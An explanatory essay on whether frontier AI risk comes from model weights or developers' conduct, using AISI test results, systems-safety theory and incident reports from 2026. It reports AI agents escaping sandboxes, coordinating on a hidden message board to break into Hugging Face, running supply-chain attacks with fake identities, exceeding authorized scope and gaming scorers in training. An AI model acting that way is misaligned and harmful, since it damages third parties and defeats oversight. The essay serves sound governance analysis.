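Both rows rise six- or sevenfold with no change to the weights. The extra computing power adds more than three hours for the weaker model and about 12 hours at the frontier, so a developer that judged its new model on the small budget would miss most of what the model had gained. Similarly, in the invented table in the first section, most of the effect came from the two factors combined. AISI found the same general pattern, with newer models gaining more from extra computing power. AISI had reported in an earlier study with the security company Irregular that, until about November 2025, extra budget rarely made much difference because many models got stuck.

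Extra computing power helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code it has written, but on a set of health questions, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual budget. The figures come from narrow exercises, so they measure capability but not whether a model would attack without being told to, or what a real defender would do.

A developer can cap how much computing power customers use on a hosted model, but not on a stolen or open-weight one.

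### Different weights in the same setting

In December 2026, AISI published the most lopsided comparison of models. It told them to take over part of Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs, while Sol failed every time. A successful run cost a median of $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

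AISI asked every model to attack and switched off the safeguards, so the difference in their results is almost purely one of capability. The task was easier than a real attack in some ways, as Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains. No person or AI was responding to the intrusion, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. These conditions don't explain why Sol failed, but they do mean that the result can't show how often Astra would get into a real company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading it that way.

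Propensity is harder to isolate. In September, AISI reported how three OpenAI models behaved in a simulated security test when nobody had asked them to attack outside targets. It tested Astra before public release, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants harmful code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra also created false identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

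The classifiers were off, so they can't explain why Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. The difference must come mostly from the models themselves, including whatever their developer trained them to do or avoid. A completed attack takes both inclination and skill, so it is less clear whether Astra was more inclined to attack or just better at finishing. Zero Energy suggests that Astra is much better at finishing. But AISI also found more unsanctioned attack activity of various kinds from Astra than from the earlier models, so greater skill is probably not the whole explanation.

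OpenAI's own tests rank the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls Astra better aligned than Sol and reports about half as many flags for serious misbehavior for Astra as for Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes another OpenAI test in which Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. Socket complains that the launch announcement left out the less flattering results from outsiders.

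OpenAI has a stake in the result, but both sets of findings could be right. A model may stay within bounds on everyday coding tasks and stray from them in a long hacking exercise. If so, there is no single answer to how likely Astra is to misbehave, just as there was none to how well it plays the ARC-AGI-3 games. Both organizations also warn that a model may behave differently when it seems to recognize a test.

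Even AISI's fixed setting included an automatic reply that could have affected the rates. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and the reply told it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks, though perhaps not all. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. The other two models never asked for permission, so a person who only answered such requests would have made no difference to them.

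More capable models don't always break more rules. AISI also measured how often five models cheated in its hacking tests by using shortcuts or prohibited actions. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for Sol, so the rate didn't rise steadily from one OpenAI model to the next. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, one of the best of the five at hacking, had the lowest rate at 7.8%. A new model's propensity to break rules therefore has to be assessed separately from its capability.

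### The European Union's answer

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes close to an official answer. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter covers "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models, and divides the sources of that risk into three groups.

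The first group is the model's capabilities, such as hacking or automating AI research. The second is its propensities, which include acting against human intentions and making things up. The third is its affordances, meaning what its circumstances allow it to do, and other features of its setting. These include access to tools and computing power, the amount of human oversight, how the developer releases the model, the number of users and poor security against theft.

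So in the EU's scheme a developer has to consider both the model and its own precautions to finish assessing the risk. The code does not specify how much weight each group should get, and the weights would vary from one risk to another. But the Act starts with the model's capabilities. It defines systemic risk as specific to "high-impact capabilities", so a weak model falls outside these duties however carelessly its developer behaves.

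## The case that the danger comes from what the developer does

The EU's scheme starts with what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan would start with the company, partly because of where they think the risk comes from. Dean Ball is a policy researcher who later joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Ketan Ramakrishnan is at Yale University. In outline, they argue:

1. Some serious risks don't come from any property of the developer's models.
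2. Others come from combining a model with other models, software or people.
3. Others arise during training or internal deployment, before any release.
4. A failure in one model or process can spread to the rest of the company.
5. Therefore nobody can work out the risk by examining models one at a time.

### Risks that don't show up in any one model

Ball and Ramakrishnan give three examples of the first premise. A developer might guard an important algorithmic secret so badly that a foreign adversary steals it and uses it to build powerful models. It might fail to properly vet an employee who then sabotages its internal safety systems. Or it might quietly abolish an internal body whose job was to prevent such failures. Testing every model the company has might not reveal any of these problems.

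The first of these dangers has already occurred. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies. (Ball and Ramakrishnan are among the paper's many co-authors, so it isn't independent support for their views.) But a stolen secret is dangerous only because someone can use it to train a model, and sabotage would matter much less at a company whose models couldn't do much damage. The examples show that the risk can be separate from any particular model the company has, but not that it is unrelated to models altogether.

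The second premise covers dangers that appear only when a company combines models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, but it has none of the dangerous non-public data about making biological threats. The other is much weaker but has some of that data. An engineer who connects them may create an agent that can find that information and act on it. Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that dozens or hundreds of small models working together are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing power to train.

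Inspectors could in principle test the combinations too, but there are a great many of them. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer has many versions of its models at once, including partly trained copies, research models, previews for partners and versions fine-tuned for particular customers. Thirty versions make 435 possible pairs and 4,060 groups of three. Almost all of these would presumably be harmless, and the developer's staff are most likely to know which ones anyone plans to connect. However, the two-model example is hypothetical, and the dangerous abilities in it come from the weights, while the developer brings those abilities together.

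The fourth premise describes a failure that spreads. Suppose a model has aims its developer didn't intend, and the developer uses it to train new models, update existing ones or watch for intruders. The model could then pass the flaw to other models or disable the systems meant to catch it. This example fits the artifact view fairly well, since the trouble begins with one bad model. But how far the flaw spreads depends on how much of the company's work that model does and whether anything else checks it, and the company decides both.

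Ball and Ramakrishnan write that there is "no such thing as a safe model per se". They are thinking of a system used by hundreds of millions of people, businesses and government agencies. An attacker might hide instructions in a web page that make an AI agent reading it hand over its user's private data. A flaw that allowed this could do enormous damage even if the model couldn't help anyone make a weapon, and attackers may discover it long after the company has finished its tests. It would then matter a great deal how quickly the company noticed and fixed the flaw.

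### Before the public has access

METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develops the third premise in more detail in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025). The paper begins with ordinary products, such as cars. Crash-testing a car before it goes on sale makes sense because the main danger is to the people who will use it. A powerful model, however, can harm the public while it is still inside the company. Someone could steal it, an employee could misuse it, or the model, working as an agent, could pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. A test shortly before release does little to reduce these risks.

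METR still thinks testing before release is likely necessary, since it can prevent harm by outside users. It also wants developers to test earlier, at the latest before many employees start using the model.

Korzekwa (2023) made a similar argument two years earlier in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*. He thought that an advanced AI might seek influence outside its test environment, and that most arguments for catastrophic risk apply equally before and after release.

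These arguments support the organization view less than they may seem to. Theft and runaway agents are dangerous during development because dangerous weights already exist. METR notes that training is much harder to reverse than release or internal use. A company can take a model off its website or stop its staff from using it, but a thief can still steal the weights as long as the company keeps them.

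The case for the organization view is much stronger on control. Before release, when outsiders may not know the model exists, the developer decides which employees can use it, what it can reach on the company's network and who monitors it.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the safety organization Apollo Research, explains why internal deployment may be riskier than release. The internal version of a model may have fewer safeguards and more permissions than the one customers get. The company may also give it sensitive work, such as AI research. If it secretly pursued its own aims while doing that research, it could influence later models. The paper also warns that a company whose AI speeds up its own research could gain a great deal of power before anyone outside notices.

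Companies have a commercial reason to keep their best models to themselves. If a model can do the work of AI researchers, who are scarce and expensive, the company furthest ahead can use it to extend its lead. Stix and colleagues think companies will likely use a growing number of their most advanced systems only internally, possibly without ever releasing them.

Outsiders know little about how often this happens. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Google used AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code, but that figure doesn't show how much of the work unreleased models did. They also acknowledge that no public evidence showed whether companies use internal systems with minimal scrutiny.

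Little had improved by January 2026, when *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) reported that governments and the public generally lacked basic visibility into internal use. When a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often improves it, but internal use produces no such signals. OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on simulated internal coding tasks, so it evidently thinks the risk is worth measuring, but a simulation can't show how much real work a company gives its unreleased models.

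### Safety as a property of the whole system

The organization view has roots in safety engineering, especially in the work of Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT. In *Safety-III*, Leveson argues, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that safety depends on the setting. For example, a gun that is safe to fire in an empty desert isn't safe to fire in a crowded mall. She calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it comes from how the parts of a system interact, so examining the parts separately won't reveal it.

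In Leveson's account, accidents happen when a system doesn't control its hazards adequately. The controls include procedures, training, inspections and management decisions as well as physical devices. They form a hierarchy in which each level sets limits on the levels below, as JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, explains. For example, a hospital's managers set rules for its nurses, and a regulator sets rules for the managers. Information also has to travel back up, or the people in charge will make decisions based on an outdated picture. Leveson thinks many of aviation's most effective safety improvements have come from changing organizations and procedures rather than aircraft.

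One of Leveson's real cases began with a nurse who didn't give a patient a necessary drug before surgery. The operation was new to the hospital, and in similar operations leaving out the drug had done no harm. Nobody told the nurse that this one was different. The doctor was confused about who should give the drug, and the electronic record didn't specify. The usual conversation between doctor and nurse didn't cover it, and no procedure required anyone to check. Everyone thought someone else was doing it. A conventional investigation might have stopped at the nurse's mistake, but punishing the nurse would have fixed none of these causes. Investigators using Leveson's approach identified them only after the same thing had happened three times.

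### A rushed test

The same method works for an AI company. In an invented example, a company has built a coding agent and wants its engineers to use it. The testers plan six weeks of tests, including long tasks that would show whether the agent goes beyond its permissions. Then a competitor announces a new model, and the chief executive cuts the tests to two weeks. The testers finish only the short tasks, which the agent passes. A month later, an engineer gives the agent an overnight job on the company's live servers. The agent runs into a locked database, finds a password in an old file and, to finish the job, copies thousands of customers' records to an unprotected folder.

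An investigator following Leveson would start with the loss, the exposure of the records, and the hazard, an agent that can reach data it should not use. The investigator would then go up the hierarchy, rather than just blame the agent or the testers who ran out of time, and ask why each person's decision made sense at the time and what might have prevented it.

| Who | What they did | What they believed | What could have helped |
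|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Gave the agent access to live servers | It had passed its tests | A list of the tests it hadn't taken |
| Testers | Ran only the short tasks | Someone would run the long ones later | A rule against using a half-tested agent |
| Safety committee | Approved internal use | The tests had found no problems | A report that included the skipped tests |
| Chief executive | Cut the tests to two weeks | Earlier models had all been fine | A safety chief who could refuse the deadline |

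Each belief was understandable, and some were true. A better-behaved agent would have prevented the accident, but any one of the changes in the last column probably would have prevented it too.

The chief executive's belief is perhaps the most dangerous. Leveson warns that a run of successes makes people think the risk has fallen when it hasn't. People who skip a step without harm conclude that the step is unnecessary, and they may go on believing this until conditions change. Here the conditions changed because the new agent, unlike the earlier models, could work unsupervised all night.

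*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes similar pressure at NASA. The agency needed frequent Space Shuttle launches to justify its budget, and the faster schedule left less time for maintenance and testing. Managers said that safety came first, but before the Columbia accident, Shuttle employees received screensavers that counted down to an important launch for the International Space Station. Dulac and colleagues think this reinforced the message that the schedule mattered more than safety.

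In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA, a method that Leveson helped to develop, to frontier AI. He found that it could identify causes of accidents that less structured methods may miss, and that frontier developers didn't describe any structured method of their own in detail. But *From Silos to Systems* (2024) cautions that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such as a plane crash, and that it needs adapting for AI.

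Leveson's theory only partly supports the organization view. The developer is one level in the hierarchy, and the system also includes regulators and customers. She also rejects the idea that an accident has a single root cause, so she would presumably reject both the claim that the risk lies in the company and the claim that it lies in the weights. The invented accident required both an agent that would use a stray password and a company that hadn't checked.

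### Whether conduct matters only because of the models

An obvious objection is that the danger comes from the model's weights, and that a developer's carelessness matters only because it lets a dangerous model do harm. If the invented company had rushed its tests of a spell-checker, no customer would have lost any data.

The objection is right that conduct alone isn't enough, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the risk comes partly from a model's characteristics. But something can be necessary for harm and still explain little about where the harm occurs. Restaurants make people ill partly because raw chicken carries bacteria, but nearly every restaurant buys chicken, so someone choosing between two should care about how each kitchen stores and cooks it. If the leading AI companies have similarly capable models, differences in how they test and guard those models will explain much of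 the difference in risk between companies.

This reply depends on the models being similar. When one company's model is far ahead, the model itself may account for most of the extra risk. The reply also fails if dangerous capabilities spread so widely that attackers no longer need anything from a leading company. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that focusing on the leading developers might not be enough then, but they think it would still be necessary because the most powerful systems would bring risks of their own.

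### How to measure an organization

If the risk comes from the company's conduct, it may come from something outsiders can't measure. A tester can give a model 100 hacking tasks and count how many it completes, but there is no similar test for how willing a company's managers are to hear bad news.

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine whole companies, using both tests of the models and confidential material such as incident reports and records of decisions. They worry about "abstraction errors", in which someone judges a whole company by examining one part of it. For example, the public product might be well guarded while an internal tool has much broader permissions. The company might turn on a new feature the week after the audit, or it might protect customers' logins well but store its weights badly.

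They describe four levels of audit. The costs below are very rough estimates, and the last column gives their expectations in January 2026. The dates for levels 3 and 4 assumed that significant investment would begin soon.

| Level | Length | What auditors could find | What they could miss | Cost | Ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Gaps between written policy and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
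| 2 | Months | Sloppy practices and cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Most corner-cutting and concealment | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

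Brundage and colleagues want to audit whole companies, but they concede more to the objection than one might expect. At the only level they thought auditors could already reach, auditors mostly examine one system and take much of what the company tells them on trust. A company-wide assessment of safety culture appears only at level 3, which they consider very difficult at present.

Culture is the hardest part of a company's conduct to measure, but other parts leave records. An auditor at level 2 could confirm whether staff had followed the approval procedure for a particular release. At the invented company, the auditor would see from the test logs that the testers had skipped the long tasks. An outsider who tested only the agent, and had time only for short tasks, would have found no problem.

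Models can be hard to measure too, as Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores showed. Korzekwa gives an older example of people training a simulated robot to grasp an object by rating its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Even an exact test score may be a poor guide to what a model will do.

Measuring an organization badly can also do harm. Leveson describes how some industries tried to promote safety by rewarding the groups with the fewest accidents and incidents. The groups reported fewer incidents, but serious accidents increased because people hid the minor incidents and nobody fixed their causes. Counting an AI company's incident reports would carry the same danger. A company that reports many incidents could be unusually careless or unusually honest, and auditors would need interviews and internal records to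 tell which.

### When the management changes

A company can stop behaving well. A new chief executive might dissolve the safety committee, or give the next model two weeks of testing instead of six. The existing model would be just as capable after the change, so a dangerous model can outlast the people who handled it carefully.

Supporters of the organization view can reply that this helps their case, because if the same weights become more dangerous once the committee is gone, the company's conduct must have been limiting the risk. This is a good account of what causes the risk, but it doesn't reassure anyone who was relying on the company's record.

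Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the assumptions behind their findings, and that the findings lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. They propose reviewing slow-changing areas such as governance and culture once or twice a year, and again after a new release or a serious incident, while monitoring the fastest-changing systems continuously. Findings about models also go out of date. Ball (2025) writes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that developers already update their models' weights almost weekly.

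Governance usually changes slowly, but a board can replace a chief executive in an afternoon. If the new executive dissolved the safety committee in February and the next review was in December, outsiders might not find out for ten months unless an employee told them or the change prompted a review. Even then, the auditors could only report it, and restoring the committee would take someone with power over the company, such as its board or a regulator.

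## What the 2026 incidents show about models and developers

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment that was supposed to contain them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published a technical report on its investigation on 26 August. Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published a separate investigation the same day.

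### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to see the most its models could do, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without direct internet access. But the agents all fetched software from one shared internal store, and they used it to get out of their sandboxes.

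OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, and some of them discovered that they could leave notes for one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used login details that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to gain administrator-level access to some of its servers, and they copied private code and data.

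About 95% of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already being sold to the public with more safeguards. OpenAI describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol, but it had trained the research model to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents.

The two investigations reached different conclusions about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI thinks they wanted solutions to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the secret code that proves a successful attack, but they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got it. If Wijk and colleagues are right, hundreds of agents attacked a real company to get around this check,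 which OpenAI had not set up.

OpenAI's instructions told the agents to use only the specified flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents recognized in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, partly because it might help the other agents. This makes it hard to accept Fortune's (2026) suggestion in July that the models may not have considered what they did cheating. Fortune also quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

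### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on others, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) puts it. The main ones in OpenAI's account are these:

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an earlier message board, and forbidden internet access | The leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
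| 27 June | Suspicious scanning of the internal network, which they traced to an ExploitGym run | They let the run continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the software store | They rebuilt the store with tighter limits and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Signs of agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | They stopped the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

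Agents had reached the internet again by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed. The break-in took place from 11 to 13 July, between the dates in the last two rows.

OpenAI says, in hindsight, that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse, because the staff who investigated the alert had found that agents were using the store both as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. Eight days later, the people in charge of the response had not realized that the board existed. This closely fits Leveson's warning about information that fails to travel back up a hierarchy.

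### What the research model learned in training

OpenAI also traced the behavior back to the research model's training. On 8 May, a training task asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, which the agent could not reach. Nobody had intended the task to be impossible. The agent tried to get online by attacking the software store, failed, and accidentally left a file there. Four days later, another agent that needed a missing file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some were using the store to reach the internet.

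Some of this behavior was rewarded in training. It happened during reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the software adjusts its weights to make whatever scored well more likely. One agent had to give a post on a practice social media site a particular time, but the site had no way to set the time. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward. Another agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. It broke into where the program was stored, copied it and also received a reward.

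When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that this sort of tampering had become more common during at least one of the research model's training runs. Unauthorized messages between agents stayed about as frequent throughout, but more serious ones, such as those that shared data, increased sharply.

Under the rule in the first section, all of this counts as a fact about the model. But the weights turned out this way because OpenAI set tasks that didn't work, rewarded cheating and left a gap in the store. The store contributed to the break-in twice, first by helping to shape the model in May and June, and then by letting the agents out in July. Holding the weights fixed and varying the set-up can reveal only the second effect.

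This account of the training comes only from OpenAI, since Wijk and colleagues did not examine it. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations into whether particular training runs reinforced an agent's misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

### Changing the set-up, then the model

After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task. It compared the plain instructions it uses in research with the scaffolding and instructions it uses in its products. The rate was more than 100 times lower with the product setup.

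If the same had been true of the Hugging Face attackers, there would have been about seven of them instead of 700. Seven might have been too few, since the agents relied heavily on one another's discoveries. But Wijk and colleagues found that a single agent obtained both the first working Hugging Face logins and the first way to read files on its servers. The figure deserves caution because OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, gives the ratio without the rates behind it, and doesn't name the model it tested. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that its products are safer than its research systems.

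The same weights also behaved quite differently depending on which tasks OpenAI assigned and how much reasoning it allowed. OpenAI had no record of any model solving 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Relative to their numbers, they appeared there about 47 times as often as the other tasks. Agents with a larger reasoning budget were also more likely to join the board.

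The second comparison, between models in the same set-up, is much harder to make because neither investigation reports how many agents ran on each model. The research model accounted for 95% of the attackers, but if OpenAI launched 19 research-model agents for every Sol agent, the two models could have been equally likely to attack.

Counting only the agents that found the message board partly avoids this problem. Wijk and colleagues searched for these agents and found records of 1,074 running on the research model and 122 running on Sol. Splitting the 700 attackers 95 to 5 gives 665 on the research model and 35 on Sol. On these figures, about 62% of the research-model agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29% of the Sol agents.

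This gap of roughly two to one may not reflect the models at all, because some agents had finished before the attack began, and Sol's agents may have finished sooner. Of the 533 agents on the board as the attack got going, more than 90% joined. The research model was probably more inclined to attack, given its training, but how much more can't be determined from the published numbers.

### AISI's runs on the live internet

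AISI had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July, and it published the number of runs for the two models involved. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine test in which agents had to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' classifiers and deliberately given the agents access to the real internet so that they could download tools. The incident therefore did not involve a sandbox escape.

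In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organizations without AISI's authorization. In the worst case, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted partners, tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to vouch for the code, much as Astra did in AISI's simulated supply-chain test. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

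AISI tested seven models. The counts below for individual runs follow from its finding that both of Sol's actions came in one run.

| | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 43 | 35 | 44 |
| Unsanctioned actions | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Runs with at least one such action | 9 (21%) | 1 (3%) | 0 |

Runs are the better unit to count, because an agent that misbehaves once may do so several more times in the same run. By that measure, Mythos 5 misbehaved about seven times as often as Sol. If the runs were independent, two models equally prone to misbehave would produce a gap this wide only about 2% of the time.

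But the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing the accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. AISI attributes most of the 19 actions to a sustained line of activity by one Mythos 5 agent. If, in the most extreme case, only one Mythos 5 agent went astray on its own and the others did so after finding what it left, the fair comparison would be one independent case in 43 runs against one in 35, which is hardly a difference.

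Faulty instructions also complicate the comparison. In some runs, AISI's prompt gave the agent the false impression that it had to go beyond the task to solve the challenge. If one model received more of these prompts than the other, the prompts would account for some of the gap. The result also doesn't match AISI's earlier study of cheating, in which the older Mythos Preview did better than Sol. Mythos 5 may well be more prone to this behavior than Sol, but 78 connected runs are not enough to be confident of that.

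The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the incident "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. He is right that the set-up made the incident possible, but it can't be the whole explanation. AISI gave agents internet access in all 122 runs, and in 112 of them the agents took no such action. AISI also found that agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge properly.

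The clean record of the other five models is only weak evidence that they are less prone to incidents than Sol. If they had been exactly as prone as Sol, they would still have had about a 28% chance of getting through 44 runs without an incident.

AISI, rather than Anthropic or OpenAI, arranged and ran the test. Strictly speaking, the organization view is about developers, so it must be extended to cover a government tester that developers trust to test their models with safeguards switched off.

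### Would better isolation have been enough?

Blocking internet access would have prevented AISI's incident, because an agent that can't reach the internet can't contact a software maintainer, whichever model it runs on. AISI now plans to justify internet access case by case, restrict where its agents can go online, and watch hacking tests as they run.

Anthropic's incidents look similar. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured evaluations. A correct configuration would presumably have kept any of the models inside the test environment, but the misconfiguration doesn't explain why an agent attacked the systems it found outside.

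Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run for them by the same contractor, the security company Irregular, which suggests that the testing arrangements contributed. To estimate how much, one would need to know how many of Irregular's other tests passed without incident, and with which models.

The Hugging Face case is harder, because OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents. They got out by finding flaws in the software store that neither OpenAI nor the store's maker knew about. Removing the store would have closed that route, and OpenAI did so afterward. But whether a sandbox is good enough depends on the model inside it. This one would have held most of the earlier models that companies have tested, because they could not have found those flaws.

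AISI similarly admits that, for its own tests, it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the agents' behavior was more severe than AISI had anticipated. People at both organizations kept an arrangement that had seemed reasonable while the models became more capable. The invented table in the first section shows the same pattern.

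Isolation is also of limited use for a product, because people buy agents partly to work with websites and other companies' systems. In another of the year's incidents, an OpenAI agent was found on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. If an agent needs the internet, the developer has to limit which sites it can reach and what it can do there, and must rely more on the model's own restraint.

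### How the incidents came to light

OpenAI was alerted on 19 July to agents that were attacking its own systems. Staff connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in the next day, after they found Hugging Face logins among the agents' files and contacted the company, which had announced a break-in on 16 July. The link might have taken much longer to find if Hugging Face had noticed nothing or if the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems. AISI's first clue was that an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

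A company that recorded fewer incidents than OpenAI over the summer may just have had worse monitoring. Nobody has published a count of similar tests that ended uneventfully, so there is no way to work out how often these incidents happen across the industry or to rank the companies.

Nearly all the evidence comes from hacking tests, often with safeguards deliberately turned off. AISI knows of no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and it isn't sure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people. The incidents are good evidence that models can do these things without being asked, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often a customer's agent will.

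The outside investigation of OpenAI also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that, apart from the removals they noted, it cut nothing important to their conclusions. They could not run the research model, and they were not asked to assess whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

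The records covered about 1,300 agents, and many ran to millions of words. This was far too much to read, so the researchers relied heavily on Sol, one of the models in the attack, to analyze them. They could not rule out that Sol had misled them. About 7% of the records contained results that the agents had falsified while testing ways to fool the scorer. The researchers noticed only small, obvious cases, but more skillful tampering would have been harder to spot. Their counts of messages and attackers are probably about right, but their account of the agents' motives is less certain.

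### The models that OpenAI withdrew

After the break-in, OpenAI kept Sol on sale with its usual safeguards but shut down the other model behind it, a research model. By 23 July, it had shut down its work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. It had still missed a saved copy from the same family, which staff found and shut down on 29 July.

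This may mean that OpenAI blamed the research model's weights more than Sol's, and thought safeguards could manage Sol. Giving up a model that has no customers also costs much less.

In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests. This is the year's clearest case of a fault in the model, because the problem was the model's behavior and not a sandbox flaw that OpenAI could have fixed to make it suitable for release.

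Even so, keeping the model off the market depended on OpenAI's staff looking for the fault and its managers giving up a release because of it. A company that tested less, or worried more about its competitors, could have put the same model on sale. Shelving a model also does nothing to prevent theft or misuse inside the company unless OpenAI restricts access to the weights, as it did with the research model.

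AISI's Zero Energy test of the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, can't show whether OpenAI had fixed the fault, because AISI told the model to attack.

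## Whether the source of a risk settles what should be licensed

The source of a risk doesn't settle what the government should license. Even if the risk lies in the model, it doesn't follow that an authority should approve models rather than license companies. Dynamite is explosive however careful its owner is, yet the United States doesn't test each stick before it goes on sale. It mainly licenses the people who make, import and sell explosives, and inspects the places where they store them.

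The argument also depends on two doubtful premises. The first is that most of the risk lies in either the model or the company, and the second is that a risk is best controlled at its source.

### Severity times exposure

The earlier calculation for theft, which multiplied the chance of a theft by the harm it would do, also works for other risks. The table below uses invented figures, with a severity of 100 or 10 on some scale of harm and a yearly chance of exposure of 10% or 1%. Each cell gives the expected harm in a year.

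| | 10% chance of exposure | 1% chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 100 | 10 | 1 |
| Severity 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

Severity roughly represents what the model can do, and exposure represents how well the company guards it. A company in the worst cell can cut expected harm from 10 to 1 either by replacing its model with one that is a tenth as dangerous or by guarding the same model ten times as well.

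These figures don't determine how much of the original 10 was due to the model. Weakening the model to cut severity would remove 9 on its own, but so would improving security to cut exposure, and together those exceed 10. If the company makes both changes, whichever comes first removes 9 and the second removes only 0.9. Averaging the two orders assigns 4.95 to each change, but this is only a convention for dividing the total reduction, and it doesn't show how much of the risk came from the model or the company.

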